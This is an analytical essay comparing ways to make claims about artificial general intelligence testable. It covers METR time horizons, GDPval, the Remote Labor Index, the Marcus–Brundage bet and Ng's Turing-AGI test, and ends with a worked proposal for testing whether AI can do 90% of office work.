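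Here L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If L is 2 and every battery in some region lies within 0.05 of a tested one, each untested battery's score there is within 0.1 of a known score, so testers needn't run the rest.

The inequality is correct, but a tester has to know L to use it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that software usually lacks this kind of continuity, and AI models can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same to us. Chojecki also measures the distance between batteries by comparing the distributions of scores they produce, so a tester would apparently need results from a new battery to know how close it is to the old ones. The argument shows exactly what we'd have to know about a system before ten scores could stand in for everything, which we don't yet know.

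### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A longer horizon is better, but the measure has no endpoint, so it avoids the question of what counts as AGI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. One way of writing the curve is:

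P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which P(t) is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's evaluation that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.8. Extending the same curve, GPT-5 reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result. Still, the example shows that "can do two-hour tasks" depends heavily on the success rate, and the curve never reaches 100% at any length.

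The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the success rate on any one task can be far from it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR cautions that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The test tasks come from a few technical fields, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project might finish much faster.

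Although the scale has no upper limit, the measure can still saturate because the list of tasks is finite. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the larger collection was soon inadequate. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the same month METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

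In November METR reported results that included new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In the second half of their title, they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

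If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours requires 2,700 hours of skilled work. If the trend continues, a comparable set of tasks a year later would require about 27,000 hours, or roughly 13 people working full-time for a year.

Outside analysts mostly trust the trend more than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with more realistic assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and one plausible kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is steadier because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect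 how fast horizons grow.

However, equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

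METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a 27-hour horizon on automatically checkable tasks may therefore still do poorly on tasks of the same length that can't be checked automatically.

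### Samples of paid work

If people care about AGI because of its effect on jobs, testers could sample jobs directly. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, architectural plans and small video games. Its judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

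The two tests came out within about a month of each other in autumn 2025, with very different results. On GDPval, the best model did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system completed six of 240 projects (2.5%) to an acceptable standard.

Both figures describe how well AI did paid work, so quoting only one could be very misleading. The freelance projects took people much longer on average, and many required video, sound or three-dimensional models. GDPval's tasks mostly produced documents, slides and spreadsheets, with all the needed information supplied at the start. Neither sample represents work in general, and neither includes physical work.

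GDPval counts ties as successes, so two equally good experts would each score above 50%. If they tied 10% of the time, each would score 55%. A score of 50% is therefore too low a threshold for matching experts. One adaptation of the test replaces the human graders with an AI model that ranks other models against one another. This makes the test cheaper to run, but the ranking no longer shows how any model compares with a person.

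Scores on such tests also go out of date quickly. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had raised the GDPval figure to 70.9%, but that score doesn't cover the models of late 2026. For those, a smaller test by the research organisation Epoch AI is more informative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One employer's tasks don't represent the whole economy, but Epoch knows exactly what it needs from its staff and could judge the results accordingly.

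### Ten tasks, eight required

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage uses a short list of tasks and a deadline. The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing any cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, the pair would count eight successes as strong evidence of the "G" in AGI.

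The deadline is the most useful part of the bet because, without one, a sceptic could never establish that the answer was no. The missing successes might still come the following year. Under this bet, the answer is no if there have been only seven successes by the end of 2027.

Requiring eight of the ten tasks prevents one badly chosen item from deciding the result, but the choice of tasks still matters a great deal. Three of them ask for books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven would still need to do one of these to pass, and very few people could. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system is less general than a typical human.

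Some items also include their own "all" requirement. One requires AI to turn "arbitrary" mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check. A single success, even on a very hard proof, doesn't show that a system can handle every proof it might receive. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, but the judges still have to decide whether those small puzzles count as "almost any new video game". The bet's panel of judges will settle such questions, but another panel might decide differently.

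Developers can also train models specifically for the tasks on a published list. A company could spend two years training a model to write excellent obituaries because they are on the list, without making it any better at writing eulogies.

### A judge with an unknown question

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work and the tasks are kept secret. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, works through a computer with a web browser and video calls. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

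The original Turing test also let judges ask whatever they liked, but it rewarded imitating humans, even in ways that are no use for work such as running a call centre. Ng notes that in the Loebner Prize contest, programs needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges.

A judge who can set any task doesn't have to list them all, just as an oral examiner in chemistry doesn't need a list of every possible question. The student has to study the whole subject because the examiner might ask about any part of it. Likewise, the developer can't prepare for particular tasks, because the test samples from an open domain.

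The judge can also look for weaknesses. Suppose a system fails one office task in 1,000. Twenty random tasks would reveal a failure only about 2% of the time. A judge who has studied such systems might choose tasks that the system fails one time in ten, and 20 of those would reveal at least one failure about 88% of the time. Passing all 20 of this judge's tasks is therefore stronger evidence than passing 20 random ones. But a deliberate search for failures doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

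Ng doesn't say how many judges there should be. If a system passes with one judge, it could still fail with up to 95% of similar judges, according to the calculation behind the rule of three. Passing with 30 randomly chosen judges lowers that limit to about 10%. This would be expensive, with several days of work for each judge and a skilled professional doing the same work for comparison, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

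The test would be slow to saturate because judges can keep inventing harder work, but this also makes results harder to compare over time. If a 2028 model failed where a 2026 model had passed, the judges might have become more demanding. The human professionals provide a partial check, since they would also struggle more with harder tasks.

Ng thinks it would be good if every system failed, because that would calm unrealistic expectations and make a collapse in investment less likely. That is a reasonable hope for a competition, but a bad reason for a judge to set harder tasks. Organisers would do better to choose judges who have no preference about the result.

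### Doing without the word

These proposals all try to make a claim about general ability testable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer that researchers stop aiming for AGI and pursue many specific goals instead. They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant, for instance, still has to decide whether to use it to summarise patients' notes or suggest diagnoses, and each use needs its own tests.

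Specific goals are much easier to test. For example, a hospital can check whether a system summarises discharge notes with no more than one serious omission in 1,000. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also compare AGI with privacy and fairness, where arguing about what the word means can be useful because it reveals what different people value.

If the field needs a single shared goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a substitute. This better explains why anyone should build AI, but it is even harder to test than AGI.

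Todd agrees that more precise terms are better where possible, and suggests milestones such as AI that can automate coding, AI research or most economically important remote work. But Todd gives a reason to keep a word for human-level generality. An AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can might act more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species, with much larger effects on growth and on who holds power.

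I think this reply succeeds for some decisions. A finance minister who wants to know whether income tax will still raise enough money in ten years needs to know how broad machines' abilities will be, which a list of separate skills doesn't show. Breadth matters here because displaced workers can move to other jobs only while machines can't do those jobs too. A hospital choosing software doesn't have this problem and can ignore the word.

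Milestones need to be defined as carefully as AGI, because a narrower name doesn't help much if the definition still requires "all" tasks. The AI Futures Project, whose terms Todd lists, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that can "fully" automate a project's coding, and another of its milestones covers "virtually all cognitive tasks".

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Yes | No | Who can check | Main omissions | Saturation |
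|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 10% each | 100% | Less than full marks on any ability | Anyone, though graders may differ | Physical skills, jobs, a human sample | When systems get full marks; no scores published for 2026 models |
| Ten faculties with a human sample | No agreed profile | Clearly behind people on any faculty | Independent auditors with private tasks | Proven links to practical work | At the top of the human sample |
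| Time horizon | None; longer is better | None | METR, and others with its data | Work that is messy or hard to score | Whenever models outgrow the longest tasks |
| Samples of paid work | Matching experts or satisfying clients, at a chosen rate | Falling short of that rate | Professionals in each field | Physical work, most occupations | Quickly for short documents, more slowly for long projects |
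| Ten tasks | Eight done by the end of 2027 | Fewer than eight by then | A panel of judges | Everything not on the list | Once AI can do eight |
| Work set by a judge | As good as a skilled human | Worse than a skilled human | The judges | Physical work, a failure rate for ordinary use | Slowly, since judges can set new work |
| Specific goals | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Usually the people who need the result | General ability | Depends on the goal |

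Time horizons are suited to measuring how fast AI is improving, and a sample of paid work suits an employer. Ng's test is the best for checking a company's announcement of AGI, because the company can't choose the tasks. None of them supports the conclusion that a system can do everything.

### Rewriting an "all tasks" endpoint

Suppose a ministry wants to know when "AI can do all office work". Here is a version that it could test:

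*By 31 December 2028, one fixed version of an AI system will have shown that it can do at least 90% of the computer work that office staff at 100 named employers did in March 2028, to a standard their managers accept, without costing more or taking longer than the staff did.*

Each part of the new claim settles something that "all" left open, and each has a price:

| Part | Choice | What it gives up |
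|---|---|---|
| Domain | Tasks of up to eight hours that staff at the 100 employers did entirely by computer in March 2028 | Meetings in person, long projects, other employers, later kinds of work |
| Sampling rule | An outside statistician draws 300 tasks at random, with longer tasks proportionally more likely | Rare tasks that the sample misses |
| Success rate | At least 90%, measured by working hours | Any guarantee about the other 10%, which may include the most important work |
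| Budget | One attempt per task, no human help, and no more money or time than the employee needed | Systems that succeed only slowly, expensively or after several tries |
| Judge | Managers in the same field at other firms, who don't know whether a person or a machine did the work | Agreement among all managers about what is acceptable |
| Date | Developers hand over the system and its harness before 1 March 2028, and the test ends by 31 December | Anything about later versions |

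If the developers hand over the system before March, they can't train it on the tasks, because nobody has done them yet. Drawing tasks in proportion to their length makes "90% of the work" mean 90% of the hours, so a hundred two-minute emails count for less than a day spent on the accounts.

The ministry should also fix the passing score in advance. It could count 20 or fewer failures among the 300 tasks as a yes, 40 or more as a no, and anything in between as undecided. A system with a true failure rate of 10% would then get a yes only about 3% of the time and a no about 4% of the time. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would get a yes about 92% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent. If the system fails every task at one employer because it can't use that firm's software, the results will be less certain than the figures imply.

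People can still object to any of these choices. A trade union might want 99% instead of 90%, and a software company might want a month to adapt its system to each office. They can argue about this before the test, and the ministry can run a second version if the union persuades it. After the test, an employer outside the hundred would still have to judge how closely its office resembled theirs.
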